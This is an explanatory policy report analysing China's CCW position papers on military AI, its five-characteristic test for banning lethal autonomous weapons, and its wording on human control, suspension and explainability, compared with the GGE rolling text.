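# China's official position papers on military AI, human control and explainability

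## What the papers are and where they were submitted

China has set out its official view of military artificial intelligence (AI) in three short papers, which its diplomats submitted under a United Nations weapons treaty. The first, submitted in December 2021, is a position paper on military uses of AI in general (the "2021 military paper"). The second, submitted in July 2022, is a working paper on lethal autonomous weapons, and it is the only one of the three that divides such weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. The third, submitted in November 2022, is a position paper on the ethics of AI (the "2022 ethics paper"), most of which applies to civilian as well as military AI.

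An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A drone that searches an area and strikes whatever its software recognises as a tank is autonomous, but one that a soldier steers onto a tank by remote control is not. The term in UN documents for the lethal kind is "LAWS", short for lethal autonomous weapons systems.

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, obliges armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, keep civilian harm proportionate to the military gain and take precautions before attacking. The Group of Governmental Experts (2018), the UN body that discusses autonomous weapons, affirmed that these duties already cover such weapons. States have argued ever since about whether autonomous weapons need further rules of their own.

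### The convention, its expert group and the consensus rule

The treaty is the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Its 128 parties include all the major military powers, as the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch stressed in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a 2025 briefing to UN members. The main treaty contains only general provisions. The bans and limits are in five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and unexploded munitions. Any party may propose another protocol, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The 1995 laser protocol is the most relevant here. States agreed to it before anyone had used such lasers, and China has twice named it as a model for a ban on autonomous weapons.

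Since 2017 the parties have discussed autonomous weapons in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). Every CCW party is a member, and other states, international organisations, campaigners and academics may attend, according to UNODA's *meetings of the group of governmental experts* page. In 2023 the parties told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", meaning the building blocks of an agreement that might or might not be a treaty. The chair, in den Bosch, began drafting these elements in 2024 and revised them from session to session, so the draft is called the "rolling text". Its five parts covered a description of the weapons, the application of humanitarian law, prohibitions and regulations, further measures, and accountability. By September 2026, 76 states had backed it as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's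 *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

The group adopted its final elements on 4 September 2026. They describe lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) as weapons that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention. They exclude cases where the person who plans or carries out the attack has chosen the specific target and when to attack it, according to the Japanese newspaper report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

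This process runs by consensus, so a decision passes only if no party objects. The CCW's Seventh Review Conference in November 2026 showed how much power that gives a single delegation. Nearly 100 countries had spoken in favour of negotiating a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons, according to a news report excerpted by the law professor Andreas Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. Magnus Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, wrote that at about two in the morning on the last night, the draft still had states "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions had been removed. The GGE now has until 2028 to write the instrument, whose legal force is still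 undecided.

Because the CCW works by consensus, proposals in China's papers can become CCW law only if every other party, including the United States and Russia, accepts them. China can also block any CCW text that goes further than its papers.

### What status the papers have

A position paper is a statement of policy that a government submits to a meeting. In its 2018 report, the GGE thanked the parties for working papers "presenting their national policies and positions", and such papers have little standing beyond that. Nobody signs or ratifies them, and a government can change its position in the next one. Calling a document a position paper rather than a working paper makes no legal difference, and Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2022 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties* lists China's position paper under "working papers". China is bound instead by the treaties it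 has joined, including the CCW and all five protocols, as its *Working paper* (2025) for that year's meeting of the parties records.

The papers also do not describe the rules of China's own army. The official English text of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) makes demands of "countries" in general and does not report what the People's Liberation Army tests, fields or forbids. China's diplomats and army have not always used the same vocabulary. In *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Elsa Kania (2018) compared the narrow definition that China's delegation gave the GGE that year with the army's dictionary of military terms. The dictionary's definition of AI weapons is far wider, covering any weapon that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy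 enemy targets automatically. The entry dates from 2011, so it is poor evidence of the army's present rules, but the difference is a good reason not to read a Geneva paper as a statement of those rules.

### The sequence of texts

China submitted all five texts below in its own name. The middle three are the papers introduced above, the first is a forerunner to them, and the last is a successor.

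| Date | Text | Submitted to |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Position paper on lethal autonomous weapons | GGE, session of 9–13 April |
| 13 December 2021 | 2021 military paper | Sixth Review Conference of the CCW |
| July 2022 | July 2022 working paper | GGE, session of 25–29 July |
| 16 November 2022 | 2022 ethics paper | Annual meeting of the CCW parties |
| April 2025 | Submission on military AI and international security | UN Secretary-General, under General Assembly resolution 79/239 |

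The foreign ministry's website lists each of the two position papers a day later than the date given here, and the UN-numbered version of the working paper is instead dated 9 August 2022.

At the CCW's Fifth Review Conference in December 2016, China supported a legally binding protocol on autonomous weapons. Kania noticed that the April 2018 paper, which Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists as "Position Paper", did not include this support. The paper defined autonomous weapons by five characteristics, which China used again in 2022 to identify the ones it considered unacceptable. But on 13 April 2018, days after the paper appeared, China's delegation told the GGE that it wanted to negotiate a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons.

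China then submitted broader papers. Li Song, China's ambassador for disarmament affairs, spoke in Geneva in support of the 2021 paper on military AI. According to Xinhua, the state news agency, Li said it was China's first proposal on regulating military AI and the first of its kind under the CCW. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) refers to the 2021 paper and invites discussion based on it.

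### The eight headings of the 2021 military paper

China's 2021 military paper covers military AI as a whole, which would include software for intelligence or command as well as weapons. It lists its demands under eight headings of a few sentences each and does not use the word "autonomous".

Two headings concern relations between states. Under *strategic security*, China asks countries, "especially major countries", to "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage". Under *military policies*, it asks that nobody make military AI "a tool to start a war or pursue hegemony". China accepts in the same sentence that countries will be "developing advanced weapon systems", and the paper contains no call for a halt.

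The next three headings deal more directly with weapons. Under *law and ethics*, new weapons are to comply with international humanitarian law, and countries should "strive to reduce collateral casualties". Under *technological security*, China demands human control of weapons. It also asks countries to restrict "the military use of AI data", but does not explain which data it means. Under *research and development*, countries should train operators and set up a way to hold people accountable for AI.

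Under *risk management and control*, China insists on avoiding the "premature use of technologies that may cause serious consequences" and calls for regulation by tier and category, but it does not define the tiers. Under *rules-making*, it calls for a "universal international regime", and under *international cooperation*, it wants developed countries to help developing ones build the capacity to govern AI.

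Some of this is plainly meant for other governments. China names no country, but the main addressee is easy to infer. The demand that major powers give up "absolute military advantage" would affect the leading power most, and in 2021 most observers would have said that was the United States. Under the heading on international cooperation, China also opposes "drawing ideological lines or overstretching the notion of national security" and calls for the removal of "man-made barriers" in science and technology. Washington had been restricting sales of American technology to the Chinese company Huawei on national security grounds since 2019. In the same passage, China asks for military AI to be regulated and for technology to flow more freely. It justifies the second request by saying that AI is dual-use, meaning that the same technology serves civilian and military ends. A government that restricts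 exports would treat dual use as a reason to restrict them.

### The 2022 ethics paper

Xinhua (2022) reported that Li Song presented the ethics paper to the parties' annual meeting. The paper's demands apply to "governments", and none of its four parts contains the word "weapon" or "military".

The part on *regulation* calls for governments to put ethics first, plan for "worst-case scenarios" and build early-warning systems for ethical risks. It lets each government set up an ethical system "suited to their national conditions". The part on *research and development* calls for governments to require developers to build ethics into their work from the start, keep AI under human control, improve the quality of their data and guard against bias. It also mentions explainability, which the 2021 military paper does not.

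The part on *utilization* deals most with civilian matters. China says governments should ban uses of AI that break laws or ethical standards, arrange compensation when things go wrong, protect personal data and make it easier for people to withdraw consent to its use. Under *international cooperation*, China calls for an international agreement on AI ethics and opposes "exclusive groups" and the "malicious obstruction of other countries' technological development", which is sharper language than it used in 2021. The paper came less than six weeks after the United States announced sweeping controls on the export of advanced chips to China, though China does not mention them.

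China (2022), *Position Paper on Strengthening Ethical Governance of AI*, was submitted to a weapons meeting, and its text offers one link to that subject. It recalls that the 2021 military paper had called on parties to observe "national or regional ethical norms for AI", and it presents its new points "in this connection". The ethics paper therefore expands on a single clause of the earlier one. China has since treated it as part of its military position, citing both position papers in the 2025 working paper as its proposals for regulating military applications of AI. The 2025 paper does not name the July 2022 working paper. This gives some ground for applying the ethics paper's general language to weapons, but doing so remains an inference, since the paper has no rule written for them.

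### The April 2025 submission

In resolution 79/239 of December 2024, the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views on military AI and international security. China replied with its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), posted on 21 April. It went to a different part of the UN from the earlier papers, one where states can pass resolutions by majority vote.

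Much of the 2021 military paper remains, including its positions that major countries should not seek absolute military advantage, that weapons must be under human control and comply with humanitarian law, that a human being is the "final subject of responsibility", and that regulation should come in tiers.

The main new phrase is a "people-centered approach in military applications of AI". China had used "people-centered" for AI in general in the ethics paper; here it applies the term to the military and links it to human dignity and human rights. It is hard to tell whether this would require anything more of an army than the older wording, and China offers to discuss the concept further with other states. China also adds a more practical proposal for a "testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels". In 2021 it had asked for tiers without mentioning tests. It still does not say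 how many levels there should be, what would put a system in one of them, or who would do the testing.

The submission omits the 2021 demands on people being able to suspend a weapon at any time, self-restraint in research, premature use and limits on the military use of data. It also drops the complaint about ideological lines and man-made barriers, leaving a milder request that governance should not hinder innovation and peaceful uses. It replaces the "universal international regime" with "governance frameworks based on broad participation and extensive consensus".

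These gaps are weak evidence that China changed its mind. Early in the 2025 submission, China cites the 2021 military paper and lists all eight of its headings as recommendations on military AI, which seems to endorse the whole paper. But the 2025 text itself refers to human control without requiring that anyone be able to stop the weapon.

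## Which autonomous weapons China calls unacceptable

In its July 2022 working paper, China proposed that states sort autonomous weapons into two categories, "unacceptable and acceptable", then prohibit the first and regulate the second. Many other governments favor a similar approach. On 31 August 2026 Brazil, speaking for 39 parties including itself, praised the GGE's draft for its "two-tiered approach" of banning some systems and regulating others, according to the United Nations (2026) transcript. Governments disagree about which weapons to ban. China would ban only weapons that have all of five characteristics, a combination an army would have little reason to want.

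### The five characteristics

Quotation marks in the table show China's own words. The right-hand column is an inference from them, since China gives no examples.

| Characteristic | China's definition | What would take a weapon outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | "sufficient lethal payload (charge) and means" | A payload that cannot kill, such as a camera |
| Autonomy | "absence of human intervention and control during the entire process of executing a task" | A person who intervenes at some point in the task |
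| Impossibility of termination | "once started, there is no way to terminate the operation" | A working off switch or abort signal |
| Indiscriminate killing | Killing and maiming "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets" | Software that attacks only certain targets, or only in certain conditions |
| Evolution | Learning from the environment without human help, so that functions and capabilities grow "in a degree exceeding human expectations" | Software that stays fixed, or that learns only within foreseen limits |

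China wants the whole debate limited to lethal weapons and argues that discussing others goes against the purpose of the CCW. Several governments disagree. According to a United Nations (2026) transcript, Panama told the GGE's last session in 2026 that the word "lethal" has no basis in humanitarian law, which protects civilians from injury as well as death and also protects their property. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) kept the word, but added that a weapon still counts if someone can use it merely to injure people or destroy objects.

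Which weapons the definition of autonomy covers depends on when a "task" begins. If the task includes choosing the search area and pressing the launch button, then every weapon that a soldier launches has had some human intervention, and none would count as autonomous. If the task begins after launch, the definition covers many missiles that armies already own. China does not specify when a task begins. On a similar question, the rolling text specifies that a weapon still counts as a LAWS when a person has set the parameters of its targets beforehand. Pakistan explained in March 2026, according to the United Nations (2026) transcript, that without such a rule a state could claim that a weapon working from preloaded data does not identify targets by itself.

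Evolution is the vaguest of the five criteria. China does not say whose expectations matter, and the engineer who trained the software may expect different things from the officer who fires the weapon. Also, if a reviewer correctly predicts everything a weapon will learn, the weapon no longer meets the definition, because its growth does not exceed expectations. China concedes part of the problem by encouraging "more specific evaluation criteria on autonomy and evolution".

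China took the list almost word for word from the position paper it gave the GGE in April 2018, with slight changes such as "indiscriminate killing" in place of "indiscriminate effects". Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2023) quote the older version in full in *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons*. The list was less unusual in 2018 than it may look now. According to the chair's summary of that session, which UNODA hosts, delegations also discussed a "stop button" and machine self-learning as possible characteristics.

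In 2018 China used the five characteristics to define LAWS, so a weapon that lacked one of them was not a LAWS. Kania pointed out at the time that a failsafe for shutting a weapon down would be enough to take it outside the definition. China's 2022 proposal uses the list to define only the weapons that should be banned. A weapon with a failsafe still escapes the ban, but it may count as an autonomous weapon that states should regulate. China added that its new categories would "not hamper further discussions of the definition of LAWS". It thus accepted talks on a wider range of weapons while keeping its proposed ban as narrow as its old definition.

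### The acceptable weapons

China describes acceptable weapons as ones that may have "a high degree of autonomy" but "are always under human control". People can use them in a "secure, credible, reliable and manageable manner" and can suspend them at any time. China says the weapons must also comply with the basic principles of humanitarian law, such as distinction, proportionality and precaution.

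The rules for these weapons would be national. China supports "tiered and categorized regulation", but wants countries to "decide on their own specific measures and implementation mechanism". At the international level, it proposes case studies, scenario workshops and exchanges of practice. A government could satisfy this half of the proposal by writing its own rules and judging its own weapons against them.

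China's descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable weapons leave some weapons in between. China calls a weapon autonomous only if people have no control over it at any point in the task, and acceptable only if they control it throughout. A weapon that people control for half its flight fits neither description. There is a similar gap between terminating a weapon's operation and suspending it. An operator who can terminate a missile's operation by blowing it up in mid-air may be unable to pause it.

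### Whether a weapon needs all five

In the working paper, China describes weapons "with all of the five characteristics" on its list as clearly "anti-human", and it suggests a legal ban only for these weapons. It says only that the international community "could consider" such a ban. China introduces the list with the words "should include but not limited to the following", which, read alone, suggest that the list is open and perhaps that one characteristic is enough to make a weapon unacceptable.

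Leaving the list open to additions would not necessarily widen the ban either. If a weapon must have every characteristic on the list to be banned, each addition exempts weapons that lack the new one. Additions would widen the ban only if a single characteristic were enough.

A more generous reading is that China meant to name the easy case and leave the rest for negotiation, since it does not say that a weapon with four of the characteristics is acceptable. Individual words should also be read with caution, because the version that China (2022) first posted is headed "Unofficial Translation", although the UN later issued the same wording in English only. Still, the paper does not commit China to banning a weapon with fewer than five of the characteristics. Bode and colleagues, writing about the 2018 version, call the threshold "extremely high".

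If each of the other four characteristics is either present or absent, there are 16 possible combinations for lethal weapons, and at least 13 of them fall into neither category. One combination has every characteristic on the list, so the ban clearly covers it. An acceptable weapon has to be under human control, stoppable and able to discriminate. Only evolution can then vary, so at most two combinations are acceptable. There may be only one, since it is hard to see how people could reliably manage a weapon that evolves beyond their expectations.

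This count is an interpretation of the text and does not come from China. Four of the combinations make little sense because they describe a weapon that people control throughout but cannot stop. Without those four, nine of the remaining twelve are still in neither category. The count also covers only types of weapon, and does not show how many real weapons belong to each.

### Three hard cases

A loitering munition is a drone with a built-in warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target. An operator might be able to call one back until enemy jamming cuts the radio link, after which it keeps searching for tanks and attacks the first one it finds. This munition is lethal, but its operator controls it for part of the task and can stop it at the start. It attacks only tanks, and its software does not change in flight. On a literal reading, it has only one of the five characteristics,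 so the ban would not cover it. It is not acceptable either, because nobody can suspend it once the link is cut.

Suppose the army launches the same munition with its radio off from the start. If the task begins at launch, the munition is lethal, autonomous and impossible to terminate, but it still lacks two of the required characteristics. Its makers could program it to abort its attack whenever it loses contact, but then any enemy with a jammer could defeat it.

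Outsiders often cannot establish the facts needed for such a classification. A UN panel suggested in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 munitions had hunted down retreating fighters in Libya without direct human control. Bode and colleagues recount that the manufacturer's chief executive maintains the drone cannot select and attack a target unless an operator pushes a button. They also mention Chinese munitions, including the CH-901, that can reportedly fly by themselves and identify and locate targets. Placing the CH-901 in either category would also require knowing whether it can attack by itself and whether anyone can then stop it.

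A ship's close-in defence gun fires automatically at incoming missiles because a human gunner would be too slow. China might say that it is not an autonomous weapon. In the working paper, China asks the GGE to distinguish automatic weapons from autonomous ones, defensive from offensive, and anti-equipment from anti-personnel. The gun is automatic, defensive and anti-equipment, which is the less worrying category in each pair. The United States defines autonomous weapons more broadly. It told the GGE in March 2026 that LAWS include close-in guns and loitering munitions, and that states have used such weapons for decades "without legal controversy", according to the United Nations transcript.

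If the gun does count as autonomous, it fits the acceptable category fairly well, because the crew can switch it off and it fires only at certain kinds of object. But the crew may have only seconds to notice that the radar has picked out the wrong aircraft. Bode and colleagues write that operators of weapons with automated targeting often have only a time-restricted veto, and that air defence operators now have a role that is both minimal and increasingly complex. A crew might therefore have the power to suspend the gun "at any time" but rarely be able to use that power well.

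A drone swarm that a person launches and can abort escapes the ban, even if the drones choose all their own targets, attack anything that moves and learn in ways nobody foresaw, because it has only four of the five characteristics. China still could not call that swarm acceptable, since it would violate humanitarian law. A swarm that attacks only military vehicles is harder to classify. It would be acceptable if the power to abort it amounts to being "always under human control", but China does not say whether it does. It is also unclear what the operator has aborted if ten drones out of fifty are beyond radio range. China's armed forces have an interest in how these questions are answered. Kania noted that on 13 April 2018, the day the delegation called for a ban, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous swarms.

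### China's case for a narrow ban

China calls the steps that lead to an attack (observation, orientation, decision and action) the "killing chain". It argues that a weapon can be autonomous at some of these steps without causing indiscriminate harm, and that reconnaissance drones raise no humanitarian concern because their autonomy plays no part in killing. China concludes that broad bans or limits could weaken countries' "legitimate defense capabilities" and interfere with peaceful uses of the technology. It also warns that broadening the discussion will bring out more disagreements and make any result harder to reach, which is a reasonable worry in a body that works by consensus.

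Autonomy at some steps may well be harmless, but that doesn't mean states should ban only weapons that are unstoppable, indiscriminate *and* self-evolving. They could ban weapons that choose and attack targets without adequate human control, and still allow self-flying aircraft. The rolling text took a similar approach. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, it included a prohibition on using LAWS that operate "without context-appropriate human control and judgement", so a lack of such control would be enough by itself to prohibit a weapon's use.

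China cites the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers as a precedent. The protocol forbids states to use or transfer lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, but armies may still use lasers to measure distances or guide bombs. This is a good precedent for banning a narrow class of weapon early while sparing the underlying technology, but a poor one for China's five-part test. The protocol covers a laser because of one fact about its design, whereas China's test also requires showing that a weapon is impossible to switch off.

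The protocol does not forbid states to develop or produce blinding lasers, either. Similarly, China's delegation told the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition that wants a treaty against autonomous weapons, that China supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing or producing them. In 2022 China wrote less specifically of an instrument "to prohibit such weapons systems", which could mean a ban on use alone or a broader ban.

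### What the ban would add

Gerald Mako, a research affiliate at the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, argued in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) that China has drawn "a remarkably narrow line" by requiring all five characteristics at once. Mako objects that this leaves out a wide range of emerging weapons, many of which China is developing, and that some of them could fail to distinguish civilians from combatants. Mako does not name the Chinese weapons, but the ban would cover none of the hard cases, including the swarm that attacks anything that moves, which supports the general point.

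Mako goes further than the text, though, by treating any weapon that doesn't meet all five criteria as permissible with "appropriate" human involvement. China's description of acceptable weapons is stricter. Some weapons fit neither of China's categories, and only existing law clearly applies to them.

Another problem is that the few weapons the ban does cover are already unlawful. Humanitarian law forbids attacks with weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target. A weapon that kills regardless of its targets is therefore illegal whether or not it has the other four characteristics. If the ban covered only use, as China's delegation wanted in 2018, it would prohibit only what the law already forbids.

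According to Bode and colleagues, China argued in 2016 that existing law was not robust enough and questioned whether legal reviews of new weapons would suffice. States carry out these reviews themselves, under Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Mako writes that China, like other major powers, reveals very little about its reviews. A treaty that named a forbidden weapon would give other states a clearer basis for objecting to it. This would help only modestly, because someone would still have to prove that a weapon had all five characteristics, and outsiders can seldom inspect the software that determines whether it can evolve.

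China would also give up little by accepting its own ban. A weapon that its owner cannot stop and that kills whoever is nearby endangers the owner's troops as well as the enemy's. Kania thought China's military was unlikely to use fully autonomous "killer robots" anyway, because its commanders highly value centralised control.

Chinese diplomats do not accept that their list is narrow. Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023) interviewed Chinese delegates to the GGE about it in *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*. According to an extract in the forum post *China's position on autonomous weapons*, the delegates said that weapons with "zero human oversight" could soon become a reality, especially in advanced countries like the United States. This is a fair reply to the objection that full autonomy is science fiction, but it addresses only one of the five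 characteristics. A weapon with no human oversight would still fall outside the ban if it attacked only tanks.

### The criteria in 2025 and 2026

China kept the same threshold through the GGE's 2025 sessions, according to Mako, who also found no new working paper or change of rhetoric in early 2026. In an October 2025 statement, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs supported negotiating a treaty "when the conditions are mature", but first wanted consensus on the "working characterisations" of the weapons and the scope of regulation. China's working paper of November 2025 gives no criteria for telling acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* quotes a ministry readout from a summit on military AI. The readout repeats wording from 2022 that weapons should "always remain under human control" and that management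 should be tiered and categorised.

The GGE's elements of September 2026 use little of China's 2018 list and describe LAWS much more broadly. A weapon can fit their description even if people can stop it, it discriminates between targets and its software never changes. The group adopted the elements by consensus, so China did not block them.

China could accept the broad description and still insist on its test of all five characteristics when states negotiate which weapons to ban. France told the GGE in March 2026 that describing the weapons does not prejudge which of them states will prohibit or restrict.

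## What the papers ask for on human control and explainability

China has asked for human control in each of its papers since 2021, but it says little about what the person in control must do or know. The table gives the official English wording. A dash means the paper does not address the point. The ethics paper's clauses concern AI in general.

| | 2021 military paper | July 2022 working paper | 2022 ethics paper | April 2025 submission |
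|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | "must be under human control" | "always under human control" (acceptable weapons only) | "always under the control of humans" | "must be under human control" |
| Suspension | "human suspension at any time" | "can be suspended by human beings at any time" | – | – |
| Responsibility | "final subject of responsibility" | – | "accountability mechanisms" | "final subject of responsibility" |
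| Controllability | "manageability" | "manageable" | "controllable" | "controllable" |
| Explainability | – | – | "explainability" | – |

### What human control consists of

In the 2021 military paper, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote that weapons "must be under human control" and that "efforts must be made to ensure human suspension at any time". The first demand is absolute, but the second only obliges countries to try, so a country that tried and failed to build a dependable abort signal would arguably have met it. The July 2022 working paper is firmer because it describes an acceptable weapon as one that people can actually suspend.

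The 2021 paper also calls for "necessary human-machine interaction across the entire life cycle of weapons", taking account of the combat environment and the type of weapon. China doesn't define this interaction. An engineer testing the software and a soldier entering a search area both interact with the weapon, so the clause doesn't guarantee that anyone is watching when it attacks. An army could also argue that less interaction is "necessary" when signals are jammed or combat is very fast.

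Countries must also regard "human as the final subject of responsibility". This rules out blaming the machine but doesn't specify whether the commander, the operator or the manufacturer should be held responsible for a bad attack. The December 2025 rolling text of the CCW GGE on LAWS is more specific. It calls for a responsible chain of human command and internal procedures to investigate possible violations.

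### Suspending a weapon and approving its attacks

In the working paper, China requires that people be able to suspend an acceptable autonomous weapon, but it does not mention human approval of individual attacks. It could hardly have required this, since a weapon that waits for a person to approve each target is not autonomous in the usual sense.

A power to suspend an attack is much weaker than a power to approve it. A weapon that needs approval does not attack if the operator is distracted or the radio link fails. If the operator can only suspend the attack, it goes ahead when the operator is distracted, and also when the link fails, unless the weapon's makers have programmed it to stop. One person can supervise far more weapons when attacks don't need approval, which is useful to an army but leaves less attention for each attack.

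China's phrase "always under human control" can be read as requiring somebody to watch the weapon continuously, but it doesn't have to be. Other governments have resisted a requirement for continuous control. On 4 September 2026, according to the United Nations transcript, Turkey stated for the record that the GGE's references to control and human judgment do not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use.

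### Meaningful and context-appropriate control

Campaigners usually ask for "meaningful human control" because a person can be in control of a weapon without having the time or information to use it well. The GGE's rolling text instead used "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which lets the amount of control vary with the circumstances. For example, a weapon might need closer supervision in a city than on the open sea. Human Rights Watch, a campaign group, accepts either term and cares more about what the term covers.

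The rolling text of December 2025 specified what human control covers. A human has to assess the legal obligations. Those responsible must be able to anticipate and control the weapon's effects, for instance by limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. The weapon must not significantly change its own mission without human intervention. People must be able to deactivate it in good time, or it must be able to destroy or disable itself.

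China's papers omit most of this list but are stricter on the last item. The rolling text would have allowed a weapon that nobody can recall if it disables itself, whereas China classes a weapon as acceptable only if people can suspend it at any time.

### "Controllable" and "manageable"

China's English texts seem to translate *kekong* (可控), the Chinese word for "controllable", in two ways. In 2021 China wanted countries to improve the "security, reliability and manageability" of AI. In April 2025 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wanted them to improve the "safety, reliability, and controllability" of AI. The two lists otherwise match, because Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both "security" and "safety". "Manageability" is therefore very probably a translation of *kekong*, as is "manageable" in the July 2022 paper, although this is an inference from the English texts.

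In English, a risk is "manageable" if an organisation can keep it within tolerable limits, perhaps by training people and writing procedures, while a machine is "controllable" if somebody can make it do what they want. The Chinese term probably stayed the same, but an analyst who compared only the English versions might conclude that China had toughened its demand by 2025. Translating *kekong* as "manageable" also hides its connection to *kongzhi*, the ordinary word for "control", which a Chinese reader would notice because the two words share a character.

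Reaching Critical Will lists the July 2022 paper in both Chinese and English. Anyone whose argument depends on the difference between "suspend" and "terminate" should check the Chinese version.

China sets no standard for either English word. It does not specify how quickly a weapon must obey a command or how often it may fail to.

### Explainability

Explainability is the degree to which people can learn why a system produced a given output. China mentions it in only one of the four papers in the table, the 2022 ethics paper. There it wrote that governments should require developers to "improve transparency, explainability and reliability" and "gradually make AI verifiable, regulatable, traceable, predictable and trustworthy". The words "improve" and "gradually" set no minimum, so a developer who made an opaque system slightly less opaque would have complied.

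The 2021 military paper, the July 2022 working paper and the April 2025 submission do not mention explainability, transparency, traceability or predictability. Reliability is the only quality on the ethics paper's list that all three ask for. China clearly knew these terms by November 2022, so it did not leave them out in 2025 because it was unaware of them. The omission may still not have been deliberate, since the 2025 submission is short and general.

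None of the papers says that a commander must be able to understand a system's output before using force. The ethics paper comes closest, saying that "relevant personnel" should "fully understand the functions, features, limitations and potential risks" of AI. An officer could satisfy this by learning in training that a system sometimes mistakes tractors for armoured vehicles in snow, but might still not know why it picked out a particular vehicle.

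### A commander who can stop the weapon but not understand it

Suppose a commander is supervising a drone as it searches a valley for rocket launchers. The drone identifies a truck as a launcher with 94% confidence and begins its attack. The picture is too blurred for the commander to check the target. The commander can abort the attack until the last second, but the software gives no reason for its choice. It may have recognised a launch tube or mistaken a load of pipes for one.

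Under China's wording, this commander's drone is under human control because a person can suspend it at any time and a person is responsible for the result. The drone would be acceptable if it were also reliable and complied with humanitarian law. The lack of an explanation would not breach the papers on weapons, and under the ethics paper it would only be something for developers to improve.

Humanitarian law might indirectly require some understanding. A speaker for Utrecht University told the GGE on 2 September 2026 that the duties of precaution and proportionality depend on being able to foresee an attack's effects, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). But the commander may know what the warhead will do to the truck and still not know whether the truck is a military target. Precaution also includes taking feasible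 steps to verify the target, which gives the commander a better legal reason to call off the drone.

The argument that control depends on understanding runs as follows:

1. A power to stop a weapon prevents a wrongful attack only if somebody uses it before the weapon strikes.
2. The commander will not use it in time without some reason to think that the attack is wrong.
3. The commander can get such a reason only by checking the target independently or by learning why the system chose it.
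4. Often the commander cannot check independently, because the target is out of sight or there is too little time.
5. In those cases, the power to stop prevents wrongful attacks only if the commander can learn why the system chose the target.

The third premise is the most doubtful. A commander might notice other warning signs, such as a drone leaving its search area or marking fifty launchers in a valley that should hold three. But these signs reveal gross malfunctions, rather than one plausible mistake like the truck.

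A defender of China's wording could reply that control does not have to work attack by attack. Soldiers already use guided missiles without being able to explain what the seeker is doing at each moment. They know from tests how the missile behaves, and they control it by choosing when and where to fire it. On this view, known reliability can replace an explanation. A plausible but false explanation could even be worse than none, because it might persuade the commander to let a bad attack continue.

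Test results help a commander decide whether to launch a weapon, but they are less useful for deciding when to suspend an attack. If a drone picks the right target in 98 out of 100 tests, a commander who orders 200 attacks should expect about four mistakes, but cannot tell from that figure which four attacks to stop. The figure also holds only in conditions like those of the tests, and an enemy has every reason to change those conditions. China asks for both reliability and a power to suspend, but does not say how reliable a weapon must be or what the person with the power to suspend it has to know.

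### Chinese defence writers on untrustworthy AI

Armies that rely on testing instead of explanations need good testing, and some Chinese specialists doubt that their own army's testing is good. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) reviewed 130 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022 for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, and focused on the 59 that discuss obstacles to military AI. People affiliated with the People's Liberation Army wrote 20 of the 59, defence industry researchers wrote 16, and academics at civilian universities wrote 12. The other 11 were by authors with other affiliations or none listed.

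Many of the writers were uneasy about using AI that is not trustworthy enough. They feared that it could start or escalate wars, kill civilians or attack friendly forces, and that it would fight less well. They worried about the army's data and sensors, and they appeared to think its standards and its testing and evaluation were not robust enough. Most were still optimistic about what AI would eventually do for the army.

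Bresnick chose the 59 articles because they discussed obstacles, so they cannot show how common such worries are among Chinese officers. Bresnick also counts recommendations as evidence of weaknesses, because openly criticising the army can damage a career. This may overstate some problems, since people also recommend improvements to things that work. Bresnick does not claim that the writers influence policy and warns that censorship may have skewed the sample. But censors are more likely to remove criticism of the army than to add it, so the doubts in the articles are probably sincere.

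The articles date from the same three years as China's CCW papers and show that specialists in China were discussing untrustworthy military AI while its diplomats in Geneva were asking for reliability. They are too old to show what the army thinks of its current systems.

### The explainability clause in the GGE

An earlier version of the rolling text called on states to ensure that the effects of LAWS were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use". This clause had been removed by 18 December 2025. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reported that the chair, Robert in den Bosch, said he had streamlined that part of the text to avoid duplication. In January 2026 Human Rights Watch asked him to restore the clause, arguing that human control is not meaningful without the qualities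 it listed.

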